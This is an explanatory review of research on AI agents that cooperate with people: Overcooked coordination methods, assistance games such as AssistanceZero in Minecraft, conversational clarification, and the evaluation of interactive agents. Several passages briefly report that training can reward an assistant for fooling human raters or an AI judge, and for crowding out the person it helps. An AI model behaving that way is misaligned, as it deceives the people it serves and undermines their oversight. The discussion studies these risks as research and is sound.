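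Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation, moves the squares and the starting positions every round. The agent still trains only with copies of itself, but a fixed route doesn't work, so it has to pay attention to where the squares and the other player are. On the original board, which it had never seen, it scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 0.955 for a perfect player. A version without a memory of the round never earned a positive score, which suggests the agent has to work out what is going on as it plays.

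The method scored lower when the game had more solutions. The researchers added a pair of pink squares, so that the players could use either colour, and the score fell to 0.404. This was still better than Fictitious Co-Play, which scored 0.251 even though it had trained on the test board.

Jha and colleagues kept the walls of the five standard Overcooked kitchens but rearranged the pots, onions, plates and serving counters. They left the standard kitchens out of training. Agents trained in a single kitchen depended heavily on its exact layout, and those trained by Fictitious Co-Play scored zero when tested in 100 new kitchens.

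Eighty people then played in two of the standard kitchens, 40 in Counter Circuit and 40 in Coordination Ring. The agent trained on varied kitchens had not practised in either one, but it outscored Fictitious Co-Play, which had (p < .001). It scored below E3T, which had also practised in both. E3T makes the training partner act at random some of the time and teaches the agent to predict what the partner will do.

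People nevertheless found the agent trained on varied kitchens more adaptive and less frustrating than E3T, and it collided with them less than any other agent did. Jha and colleagues suspect it lost points by getting out of people's way and going along with their less efficient plans.

The advantage of varied kitchens over varied partners is less clear when the agent can practise in the kitchen where it will work. Kang and colleagues retrained both kinds of agent and paired each with agents from other runs of the same method. Fictitious Co-Play, which uses varied partners, did better in Counter Circuit (107 points against 52), Forced Coordination (140 against 81) and, slightly, Cramped Room. Varied kitchens did better in Coordination Ring (175 against 166). Differences in training may explain some of these results, but the ranking evidently depends on both the kitchen and the training setup.

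### Varying both at once

Jha and colleagues had little success when they trained an agent with both varied partners and varied kitchens. Adding E3T's partly random partners to their method lowered the average score with unfamiliar software partners in the standard kitchens from 130.51 to 28.21. They thought that changing the kitchen and the partner at once made training too noisy, and that the agent needed a larger network and more time.

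Zhang and colleagues later found a way to combine them. They first showed that varied surroundings alone may not be enough, using a foraging game in which two agents had to go to the same one of two goals and stay there. Self-play and Fictitious Co-Play failed when the goals moved. Cross-Environment Cooperation handled new goal positions but did much worse with a new partner. This is probably because two players who know where the goals are must still choose the same one, and each training run can produce a different rule for choosing.

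Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, follows the two steps of Fictitious Co-Play but uses many kitchens in both. Six partners each train by self-play, and the researchers save early, middle and late versions of each. A new agent then trains with these 18 frozen partners. In the foraging game, when both the partners and the goal positions were new, the method scored about twice as much as Cross-Environment Cooperation.

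The researchers also gave the new agent a second task, which was to predict what the game would look like one timestep later. Its network condenses what it has seen so far into a set of numbers, z, and uses z both to choose its own action and to make the prediction. The prediction loss is

L = −log P(next state | z, own action)

which is large when the network gave a low probability to what happened. Training maximises the average score over kitchens and partners minus λL, where λ sets how much prediction counts. Suppose the partner is standing at a pot with an onion. To predict whether the pot will have one more onion at the next timestep, the network has to predict whether the partner will put it in. To do well, it therefore has to keep track of the partner as well as the kitchen.

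When Zhang and colleagues removed the prediction task, scores with unfamiliar agents dropped. With the task in place, a simple classifier could predict from z whether a software partner was an early, middle or late version, and its accuracy improved during the round. When they applied the same classifier to games with people, those classified as most skilled also reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, though the match was loose.

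The agent also acted on this information. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the agent holds an onion, the nearest pot contains one onion, and a pot further up contains two. The agent tended to use the nearest pot with a skilled partner, but with a beginner it tended to walk to the further pot and add the third onion, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

In the live test, the researchers assigned each of 73 people to Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. Each person played one 200-timestep game with each of six agents in random order. One agent came from Cross-Environment Co-Play. The other five came from Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi, Cross-Environment Cooperation, PACE (the adaptive agent that NestRL had outscored) and a method that rewards a pool of partners for acting unpredictably as a group. The Cross-Environment Co-Play agent scored significantly higher on average than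 all the others, even though it hadn't practised in the test kitchen and four of them had. People also rated it the most adaptive, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in their way.

Zhang and colleagues' agent succeeded without having the most varied partners in any one kitchen. The team measured how differently the partners in each pool acted in the same situation, with zero meaning that they all acted alike. CoMeDi's pool scored 0.429, Fictitious Co-Play's 0.309 and the team's own 0.299. As Sarkar and colleagues had argued, a measure like this also counts differences that don't matter for teamwork, so it may be a poor guide to how useful a pool is. The prediction task and the varied kitchens may have helped the agent more than the variety of its partners.

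### Why researchers still test with people

All five of these methods train without human partners, but the researchers tested every one with people, and software tests would not have been a safe substitute. Jha and colleagues' agent beat E3T on average across the five standard kitchens when the partners were software, but E3T scored higher with people in two of those kitchens. A developer who relied on the software scores would have chosen the agent that made fewer soups with people, although people liked that agent better.

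Supporters of simulation can reply that their claim is about training. A team could train an agent entirely in software and then bring in a few dozen people to test it. This is much cheaper than recording enough human play to train on, and the live results show that this approach can work.

But these tests mostly cover first meetings between a person and an agent. Rounds lasted a minute in Strouse et al. and Kang et al., and 200 timesteps in Jha et al. and Zhang et al. In most cases, a person played with each kind of agent only once per kitchen. This suits research on zero-shot coordination, but it gives people little chance to learn an agent's habits or find its weaknesses.

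*CooT* had people play eight rounds in a row with each agent. Its own agent averaged 63.5 points, an agent that only imitated good play averaged 51.0, and two agents trained with varied pools of partners averaged 53.0 and 40.5. So agents trained with varied partners can lose their advantage over simple imitation when people play with them for longer. But the winning agent had also learned only from games between software agents, so the result doesn't count against simulation in general. Unlike the others, it could look back over its last five rounds with the same person.

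Overcooked may also be an unusually easy game to train an agent for without human data. Gessler and colleagues concluded that the original game is a poor test of zero-shot coordination, because most failures come from situations the agent has never seen. Training with beginners, blocked partners and rearranged kitchens exposes an agent to many unusual situations. But in Overcooked V2, Gessler and colleagues found that seeing every kind of situation was not enough. Some of its kitchens require players to work out how to signal to each other during the round, and practice with software partners may not prepare an agent for the signals a person would choose.

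The most serious limit is that the researchers decide in advance what counts as success. In Fictitious Co-Play, every partner in the pool trains only to deliver soup, including the early versions that do it badly. A person might want to keep one pot free, or to let a child do the cooking while the agent fetches plates, but training with this pool doesn't reward an agent for finding that out. Strouse and colleagues acknowledged that their method needs a known and fixed reward, and that it may produce poor partners if people approach the task in a way the reward doesn't reflect. *CooT* trained with software partners that had hidden preferences, but its designers still had to choose which game events those preferences could be about.

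There is good evidence that an agent trained only with software partners can work with a stranger for a few minutes on a task with an agreed score. In the one large direct comparison, such an agent worked with people better than one trained with a model of human play, although that model was built from very few games. Strouse and colleagues suggested that combining the two approaches might work best, using training partners that are both varied and humanlike.

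## The view that an assistant should treat the person's goal as unknown

Some researchers use assistance games for cases like the cook who wants to keep one pot free, where the assistant has to work out the person's goal from what they do. For years these games were mostly theoretical because researchers could solve only those with fewer than 20 possible goals. In 2025, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft, where there were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Their study is the main evidence that the approach can work with people.

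### How an assistance game works

An assistance game starts with a state of the world, s, and a goal, θ, drawn from a probability distribution that the person and the assistant both know. Only the person sees θ. At each timestep, the person chooses an action a_H from one set of actions and the assistant chooses a_R from another. The world then moves to a new state, and both players receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ).

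The person's policy, π_H, chooses an action from the current state and the goal. The assistant's policy, π_R, has to work from the history of states and actions instead. Together they try to maximise the joint return

J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, a_H,ₜ, a_R,ₜ; θ) ]

where E is the average over goals and chance events, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) develops an early form of this game, which Fern and colleagues first presented in 2007. The assistant isn't told the person's goal, such as which dish they are cooking or which folder they are looking for on a computer. It can also do nothing if it decides that the person is better off without help.

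They proved that finding the best assistant can be extremely hard even in a world without chance events. But they found an easier case, in which the person always takes up useful help and useless help does no harm. Suppose there are eight equally likely dishes, and the assistant always prepares the step that most of the remaining dishes need. Each time the person does something else, that rules out at least half of the remaining dishes, so the assistant can guess wrong at most three times. In two game-like environments, assistants built on the general framework substantially reduced people's work.

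### Why a person might teach

Fern and colleagues treated the person as part of the environment. The assistant could learn the person's habits, but the person did not adjust to what the assistant didn't know. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made the person a second player who can choose actions partly to inform the assistant. It extended inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from someone's behaviour and usually assumes that the person is doing the task as well as possible while the learner watches. But making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make it, because the robot doesn't see where the spare supplies are.

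In their numerical example, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a person working alone would make two staples. A robot that expects this would conclude from two staples only that θ is below 0.5, take the average of that range, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to this person. If the person instead gives up 0.02 by making one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

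A person who knows that a robot is learning therefore has reason to act differently from a person working alone, and recordings of people working alone would not show the difference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two kinds of demonstration in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen goals. The robot did better after demonstrations meant to teach. Because the teachers were programs, the test shows that teaching helps the robot learn, but it doesn't show that people teach this way.

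Teaching works only if the assistant interprets the lesson as the person meant it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what an assistant should conclude from an action depends on the person's whole policy, including what the person would have done with a different goal. The best pair of policies in the office supplies game assumes that both players agreed on a code beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged is infeasible in practice. The players in an assistance game can therefore follow conflicting conventions, just as two strangers working in a kitchen can.

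### What uncertainty does to an assistant's choices

Supporters argue that an assistant trained to treat the person's goal as unknown will wait, ask and accept correction without a separate rule for each. Suppose an assistant can add a block to a house. Placing the block earns 1 point if it belongs and loses 1 if it doesn't, and the assistant is 60% sure that it belongs. Placing it now earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average. If the person's next move will show whether the block belongs, the assistant can wait and place it only if it does. With a discount factor γ of 0.95 for the one-step delay, waiting earns 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 points on average. If the person's moves won't settle the matter but a question would, asking is better than guessing as long as the question lowers the score by less than 0.37 points. If the assistant is 99% sure, it does better to place the block at once.

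Correction works similarly. If the person removes a block, the removal is evidence about θ. Because the assistant's reward depends on θ, the assistant has reason to change its plans. The off-switch game applies this reasoning to a person who can turn the assistant off.

Chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate responses and the model learns to produce ones they would rate highly. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, argue that this can reward an assistant for looking helpful. People sometimes approve of unhelpful responses that fool them. They also usually judge one response at a time, which discourages the assistant from asking questions that would help later. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the goal itself. For example, if the goal is a program that passes a set of tests, some of which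 the user can't see, the assistant has reason to look for bugs the user would never notice.

The argument requires someone to supply the true goal during training. This is easy in Minecraft, because the software has a record of which house the simulated person is building. For an ordinary request, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest having another language model judge the result against a written description of the task. They expect this to produce less deception than human ratings, because the judge would be as capable as the assistant and would have the task description. An assistant could still learn to fool the judge, so the advantage depends on how good the judge is.

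### A house that the assistant cannot see

To test the approach on a larger scale, Laidlaw and colleagues built a simplified Minecraft world measuring 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Each position holds one of ten block types, including air. A player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, which makes more than 20,000 actions in total, though most are unavailable at any given moment. Blocks never run out. The goals are houses that people had built for an earlier Minecraft study, scaled down where necessary. The person sees the goal house as a transparent blueprint over the game, but the assistant can't see it.

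The reward comes from edit distance, d(s, θ), which is the number of blocks that the players still have to place or break to turn the current structure into the goal house. If s′ is the state after both players have acted, the reward is how much the distance fell:

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

The two terms appear in the opposite order in the paper, which would reward mistakes, but the reward described in the accompanying text is +1 for a correct action and −1 for an incorrect one.

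Without discounting, these rewards would add up to the distance at the start minus the distance at the end, so a wrong block that somebody later removed would not lower the total. The researchers set γ to 0.95, so removing a wrong block 20 timesteps later recovers only about 0.36 of the lost point. The reward has no term for the person's effort, so the assistant saves the person work only as a side effect of getting the right blocks into place sooner.

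Some help requires very little knowledge of the goal. An assistant can dig out a house's foundation once the person has marked its outline. Decorations come last and require much more specific information. The task can therefore distinguish an assistant that has a rough idea of the house from one that has worked out the details.

### Why ordinary training produced an idle assistant

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a widely used algorithm that makes actions more likely when they lead to more reward than expected. An agent trained with PPO easily learned to build houses when it could see the goal. But an assistant trained with PPO to help a simulated person without seeing the goal built 0.0% of the house. Working alone, the simulated person completed about 71% of the house with about 200 place and break actions, and this assistant hardly changed either number.

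The researchers think the reward was too noisy. It depended partly on what the simulated person did, and the assistant could lose a point even when it made a sensible guess about the house. The clearest signal early in training was that the assistant usually lost points when it placed or broke a block, so it learned to leave the blocks alone.

They then changed the reward so that the assistant earned points only for its own actions, and added an extra training signal for choosing the right type of block. They also removed the network's memory, which had not helped. The best PPO assistant built 7.2% of the house and saved the simulated person about nine actions.

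Laidlaw and colleagues warned that rewarding an assistant only for its own actions "could be dangerous", because the assistant might stop the person from acting so that it could take those actions itself. With a shared reward, a correct block counts the same whoever places it. If only the assistant's blocks count, the assistant gains by placing them before the person can, or by getting in the person's way. The researchers didn't report that their agent did this, but a small change made to improve training can give an assistant a reason to work against the person it is meant to help.

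### Predicting the goal and planning around it

PPO had to learn both what the person was building and how to help from the same noisy reward. The team's method, AssistanceZero, separates these two tasks. It extends AlphaZero, the program that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves.

The network takes the history of the game as input and has four outputs, or heads. The first two, which AlphaZero also has, suggest the assistant's next action and estimate the total reward still to come. The third predicts the goal by giving a probability for each of the ten block types at every position in the world. The fourth predicts the person's next action. The training data includes the goal house and the simulated person's actions, so the network can learn both predictions directly instead of inferring them from the reward.

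Before each action, the assistant uses the network to play out possible futures. At each step of an imagined game, it picks the action a with the largest value of

Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a))

where h is the history so far. Q is the average reward that has followed this action in earlier simulations, and π is the probability that the first head gives to it. N(h) counts all earlier simulated choices at this point in the game, and N(h, a) counts those that chose a. The second term favours actions that the network thinks promising but the search has rarely tried. The assistant then draws a reply from its predictions of the person's next action. It can't look up the reward, because it doesn't know the goal, so it averages over its predictions:

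R̂ = Σ_θ R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) · p(θ | h′)

where h′ is the history including the imagined actions. If the network gives a block a 90% chance of belonging to the house, placing it is worth about 0.8 points.

With the same simulated person, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house and cut the person's actions from about 200 to 158. It did equally well when the researchers turned off the search after training and had it follow the first head alone. So the search helped by training the network, and the advantage over PPO did not come from extra computation during play. Without memory, the assistant again built nothing useful, since most of the evidence about the goal comes from what the person has already done.

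### A simulated person with human habits

Laidlaw and colleagues still needed a simulated person whose behaviour would prepare the assistant for real people, so they compared eight models. Two had learned by trial and error to build as efficiently as possible, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. Three were trained to imitate recordings of people (behaviour cloning). The last three combined the cloned models with planning, using a method called piKL.

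All the recordings came from five people, who built 18 houses in total. In half of the games they built alone, and in the other half an experienced Minecraft player helped without seeing the goal. One model in each group of three used the games played alone, one used the games with a helper, and one used both. The table compares the models that used both with the two that used no recordings. Prediction error in games played alone is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the action the person took.

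| Simulated person | Prediction error | House complete after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Cloning with planning | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

If the error uses the natural logarithm, 1.89 means the model typically gave the person's actual move a probability of about 15%, and 6.85 means about 0.1%. The efficient builders were therefore almost useless for predicting people, and they also built far too fast. The cloned model predicted single actions best but built too slowly, probably because its small errors accumulated, as they do for copied players in the kitchen.

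Planning mostly fixes this. The combined model runs the same kind of search as AlphaZero, with the cloned model in place of π in the formula above. When the cloned model drifts towards a pointless action, the search finds that the action earns no reward and favours another that a person might also take. A larger c keeps the model closer to the recordings and gives less weight to reward. The model built faster than people with c at 10 and more slowly with c at 50, so the researchers chose 30.

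They then trained an assistant with each simulated person and tested it with all eight. The assistants trained with the combined models did best overall, and those trained with the efficient builders did worst. Training with varied partners had been enough to produce good teammates in Overcooked, but here the assistant has to infer the goal from how someone builds. If it trains with a simulated person who builds unlike any human, it learns to infer the wrong goals from what real people do.

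When the combined model planned ahead, it assumed that the other player would do nothing. It could copy helpful habits from the recorded games, but it never planned its block choices to inform the assistant. AssistanceZero therefore finds the best response to a fixed human policy, much as Fern and colleagues proposed. It does not solve the full game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which the person's choices also respond to the assistant.

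### Sixteen people and their houses

Laidlaw and colleagues compared their assistant with two that learned by imitation. For the first, they trained a network to predict the builder's next action in 10,000 games played by the cloned model, with the goals hidden. This assistant resembles an autocomplete tool, which acts when it is confident of what the user will do next. They made the second by training that network further on the experienced helper's recorded actions, which they call supervised fine-tuning. They tried 540 combinations of settings to get the best version.

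In simulation, the combined model took 245 actions to complete about 90% of a house when working alone, 241 with the fine-tuned assistant and 179 with AssistanceZero. AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house, and the fine-tuned assistant built about 3%.

In the live study, 16 people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in an order that varied between people. Nobody told them which helper they had. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the fine-tuned assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. The 90% confidence intervals extend 0.3 to 0.5 points either way, so the gap between the two AI assistants is clear despite the small sample. People also took significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < .05, one-sided).

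Participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant handled corrections. In one game, it built the walls of a house too high. The person broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then broke the others along the top of the wall.

A made-up calculation shows how the prediction of the goal could produce this. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that the wall should be four blocks high and a 30% chance that it should be three. Suppose also that a person who wants three would break a block in the fourth row half the time at this point, while a person who wants four would do so by mistake 2% of the time. After seeing the person break one, the assistant should put the probability of a three-block wall at

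(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.02) ≈ 0.91

Breaking another block in the fourth row is now worth about 0.91 − 0.09 = 0.82 points, so the assistant breaks the rest of the row. It does this without a hand-written rule. The network had learned from many houses that the top of a wall is usually level, so a single correction changed its predictions for the whole row.

The assistant could misread a person's action for the same reason. If the person removes one block to make a window, the assistant might start lowering the wall, because the action fits both goals. The person would then have to correct the assistant again, this time by putting blocks back. This mistake would be less likely if many of the training houses had windows, but a feature that no training house had would still be hard to convey.

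The result is relevant to oversight because it shows that an assistant can extend a correction beyond the block the person touched while both are still building. However, the test was easy because the person could see exactly what the house should look like, wrong blocks were easy to spot, and every mistake was reversible.

The comparison with other training methods is also limited. The fine-tuned assistant was trained to help using only nine recorded games with one helper, whereas AssistanceZero was trained on a huge number of simulated games in which the software had access to the correct goal. AssistanceZero's advantage may come partly from that training.

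Laidlaw and colleagues did not train an assistant on human ratings. They explained that the usual procedure asks people to compare single responses, and that people could not easily judge whether one step to the left was more helpful than one step up. More than half of an assistant's actions are such movements. They could have asked people to compare longer stretches of play, although this would have departed from the usual procedure. The study shows that the assistance game beats imitation on one building task, but it doesn't test the claim that training on ratings produces assistants that only look helpful.

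### Guarantees for repeated games

There is no proof that AssistanceZero's assistant comes close to the best possible one. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives guarantees for a simpler game. In each of T rounds, the person learns their current preference θₜ and takes one action. The assistant sees the action, responds with one of its own, and then sees the reward. The preference can change from round to round, but not in response to what the players do.

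The researchers measured success by assistance regret. They took the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned over the same rounds, multiplied it by a factor α, and subtracted what the players earned:

Regret = α · max Σₜ r(π*_H, π*_A; θₜ) − Σₜ r(π_H,ₜ, π_A,ₜ; θₜ)

Their algorithms work with α = 1 − 1/e, which means that in the long run the players earn at least 63% of what the best pair would have earned. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction, unless a widely held belief about which problems computers can solve efficiently is wrong.

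The limit comes from the large number of possible pairs of policies. An assistant's policy works like a menu, with one response for each action the person might take, and the person picks whichever item suits their current preference. Each new item adds less when the menu already has good ones. These diminishing returns let an algorithm quickly find a fairly good menu, though not always the best one.

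Ignoring slowly growing factors, the regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^(3/4). The bound on average regret per round therefore shrinks as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree in advance on a code that lets the person announce a new plan through a sequence of actions, the regret grows only as √T, and halving the per-round bound takes only four times as many rounds.

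In both versions, the person changes plans rarely and the assistant adapts quickly to the current plan. That division of labour seems sensible, but the guarantee covers only people who follow an algorithm for their part. The assistant also has to see the true reward after every round. If a person had to report it, the assistant might again learn to make its work look good.

The proof also doesn't cover the Minecraft task, where the goal stays the same for hundreds of actions and each action changes what the players can do next. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues list long interactions under a fixed preference as a problem for future work.

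### Assistance games in conversation

The same idea is useful for language models, because people's requests are often ambiguous. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) defines a conversational assistance game in which messages count as actions. The reward is the value of the result to the user minus a penalty for the burdens of the exchange, such as the time the user spends reading and answering questions.

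The REVOIR method requires no further training of the model. The model first lists several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates how the user would answer a question under each meaning, and what it could do with the answer. This gives the value of asking, V_ask, from which it subtracts penalties for the question and the answer. It also estimates V_act, the value of acting immediately, and asks only if V_ask is larger.

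Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings, a correct result is worth 1, and each question or correction reduces that value by k. Acting immediately yields 0.5 on average and asking first yields 1 − k, so asking is better whenever k is below 0.5. But if the user can correct the assistant afterwards, acting first yields 1 − 0.5k, because the user has to correct it only half the time, and this is better than asking. This reasoning depends on the mistake being reversible. If the assistant has deleted the wrong files, a correction comes too late, and the calculation has to include the lasting harm.

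Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on household tasks in which a simulated user had hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. When REVOIR also had example users to learn from, it satisfied 56–59% of the preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. On ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR asked less when the user could correct its answers, while every other method in that comparison asked more. Models that simply reasoned for longer before replying generally asked for less clarification.

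All of these users were language models. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user on whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, a reasonable rate that still allows for many errors. The researchers call testing with real users an important next step.

*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) describes a way to train an assistant for a similar game, in which the user has information about the task that the assistant lacks. The reward measures performance over the whole conversation, minus a penalty for the number of turns and the length of the messages. This training again requires a simulated user. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compares versions of the same small model trained with different simulated users. In a test of 1,024 tasks, the version that had practised with specially trained simulators satisfied the most requirements on average.

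That test used checklists rather than live users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes itself as the first systematic study of how the choice of simulated user affects an assistant's ability to work with people. According to *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), a previous project that trained assistants with simulated users had reported only a preliminary study with five human participants. The Minecraft study was also small, with 16 participants, but they built houses with the assistant.

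### When people do not know what they want

A former intern at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, where much of this work began, is more doubtful. In the essay *Post mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*, the researcher writes that assistance games were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings, and that the theory was not very fruitful. By 2022, developers had settled on the cruder method of training a model of human preferences and then training an assistant to satisfy it. AssistanceZero and REVOIR weaken the complaint that assistance games are too hard to apply, but both avoid much of the difficulty by fixing a model of the person in advance.

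The essay's other objection, which is harder to answer with more computing power, is that an assistance game assumes the person knows θ from the start, yet people often find out what they like by trying it. Someone who has never eaten durian can't show an assistant whether to buy it. The researcher's own paper studied a person who learned their preferences through experience, so the assistant had to track what the person believed about those preferences. The blueprint in the Minecraft study removed this problem. Without one, a person designing a house might decide on the height of a wall only after seeing it, and would then break blocks because they had changed their mind rather than because the assistant had misread them.

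Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed an assistant that tries to increase the person's ability to control the environment without inferring the person's goal. They argued that goals are difficult to infer when there are many of them or when nobody can list the candidates. AssistanceZero has since handled an enormous number of goals, but they were all houses of a familiar kind. An assistant that only increased a person's options could help with a plan that no designer had foreseen. But that objective alone gives the assistant no reason to prefer a wall of three blocks to one of four.

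## Whether recordings can predict how an agent does with a live person

The Berkeley team built its simulated Minecraft players from recordings of five people, but it needed live tests with sixteen others to show that the assistant helped. Such tests are slow, so a developer who trains hundreds of versions of an agent can't run one for each. Using recordings to pick the best version would be much faster.

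Whether recordings can predict how an agent does with a live person depends on how the developer uses them. The main evidence comes from DeepMind's work with its virtual playhouse between 2020 and 2022. Agents that were better at predicting recorded human actions did not reliably do better with people. A better test was to replay a recording up to an instruction and then let the agent take over. This test ranked agents in largely the same order as live play did, but it only covered tasks in which the person didn't have to respond to the agent.

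### A house with a setter and a solver

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first version of the house, with rooms arranged at random for each game. Two players, a setter and a solver, each control a simple robot. The setter gets a prompt, for example to ask the other player to lift something, then looks around and types an instruction or question in their own words. The solver carries out the instruction or answers the question. In one game, a setter asked for the object next to the magenta table, apparently meaning a red aeroplane. The solver instead lifted a blue keyboard that was also next to the table, which still fit the request.

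The researchers recorded 610,608 two-player games, totaling about two years of play. The setters gave more than 320,000 different instructions, far too many to write a scoring program for each, so the researchers relied on people to judge success.

Those judgements only became useful once the agents had learned to copy recorded play. If an untrained agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, nearly all its ratings are failures, and they contain almost no information about how to improve.

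*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers followed imitation training with a cycle of live play, human feedback and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Raters gave the feedback by watching recordings of the live games and marking the agent's progress and mistakes. They made about 5.1 million marks, and Google DeepMind put the total play time at more than 25 years.

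In some games, a second person watched from the agent's point of view. When the agent was clearly failing, this person took control of its robot, finished the task and handed control back. Unlike recordings of two people playing, recordings of these games show the agent's own mistakes and how a person would correct them.

### Turning marks into a reward

Raters would have found it hard to compare two whole games, because each had its own rooms, tasks and conversation. The researchers instead compared moments within one game. They used the marks to train a reward model, which gives a number, U, to everything that has happened up to a given moment. If a rater put a positive mark between an earlier moment t and a later moment t′, the model should prefer the later one. The probability that it does so is

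P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(U(t′) − U(t))))

and training adjusts U to make this probability high. After a negative mark, training pushes U the other way. Suppose the setter asks for an orange duck. If U rises by 2 when the agent picks up the duck, the model is about 88% confident that this was progress. The agent's reward at each timestep is the change in U, so it earns 2 points for picking up the duck.

A weakness of this method is that raters tend to judge what has just happened. If a plan requires the agent to move something out of the way first, a rater may mark that step as a mistake, and the agent may learn to avoid it.

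For this practice, the software recreated the room from a recorded game and replayed everything the setter had done and typed, while the agent was free to act. The researchers chose this method because training by trial and error takes far more games than people could play live. But a replayed setter could not answer questions from the agent.

In the live test, setters played five-minute games with the agents and gave an average of 3.5 instructions per game. The agent succeeded 89% of the time, which is about 92% of human solvers' success rate and significantly more often than an agent that had only learned by imitation. It also finished sooner. So practice with recordings of people, combined with live data and human judgements, can prepare an agent well for live players.

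The tower-building agents' success rate rose from 28% to 57% and then 72%, compared with 61% for people. The researchers collected 55,000 live games in the first round and 66,000 in the second. But the success rates came from recorded scenarios, so they don't show how the agent would cope if the setter changed their mind halfway through the build.

The human score may also be easy to beat. On an earlier set of recorded scenarios, people averaged 73%, although experts came close to 100%. The researchers reviewed 100 of the human failures and found that in 25 the player had not attempted the task, while 41 came from how raters had judged the result. An agent can therefore beat the average paid player on such a test without necessarily being better than a careful one.

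### Three tests without a live partner

In *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), the team compared three cheaper tests with live play.

The test that needs the fewest resources measures how much probability an agent gives to the actions people took in recordings it did not train on. It weights every moment equally, although players do nothing most of the time and a task may depend on a single grab. Suppose a recording has 99 idle moments and one grab. An agent that gives the idle moments a probability of 99% and the grab 1% has an average error (−log p) of about 0.056. One that gives the idle moments 93% and the grab 90% has a higher average error, about 0.073, so the first agent scores better even though it would almost never pick anything up.

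The researchers had seen a similar problem in 2020, when agents that both copied people and practised in the house were worse at predicting recorded actions than agents that only copied, but completed more tasks.

Scripted tasks avoid this problem by testing whether the agent gets something done. A program tells the agent, for example, to put one object next to another, then checks the result. But somebody has to decide how high an object must rise to count as lifted, and no simple program can judge an answer to "what are you looking at right now". Agents trained directly on six scripted tasks did well on those tasks but poorly on instructions that people had written.

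The third test, the Standardised Test Suite, starts from recordings of two people. The researchers chose ten scenarios in each of 16 categories, such as lifting objects or answering questions about colour. The software replays a recording while the agent watches from the solver's position without controlling anything. At a set point, often just after the instruction, the agent takes over for a fixed time. In one scenario, the setter asks the solver to use a pillow to touch the candle to the right of a yellow candle. One agent did this, but another picked up the yellow candle and touched a cushion with it.

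Each agent plays every scenario ten times, which gives 1,600 attempts. Raters watch the videos and mark the first moment of success or failure. An agent's score is the share of its attempts that succeed.

The researchers used rank correlation to compare each test with live scores. For n agents without ties, this is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an agent's position in the two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. With four agents, swapping two neighbours gives 0.8. Moving the agent in third place to the top gives 0.4.

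| Test | Rank correlation with live scores |
|---|---|
| Prediction of recorded actions | 0.46 |
| Scripted tasks | 0.64 |
| Standardised Test Suite | 0.81 |

The advantage of the suite over scripted tasks is less certain than the table suggests. The published p-values imply that the comparison covered only about 19 agents, which would give rough 95% intervals of 0.56 to 0.92 for the suite and 0.26 to 0.85 for scripted tasks. The study also included deliberately handicapped agents, such as one that could not see, which any sensible test should rank low. Developers usually have to choose between several good agents, and a test that separates good agents from terrible ones may not help much with that. The researchers found that prediction accuracy had this weakness and was little help once agents were reasonably competent.

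### What the suite saves and what it misses

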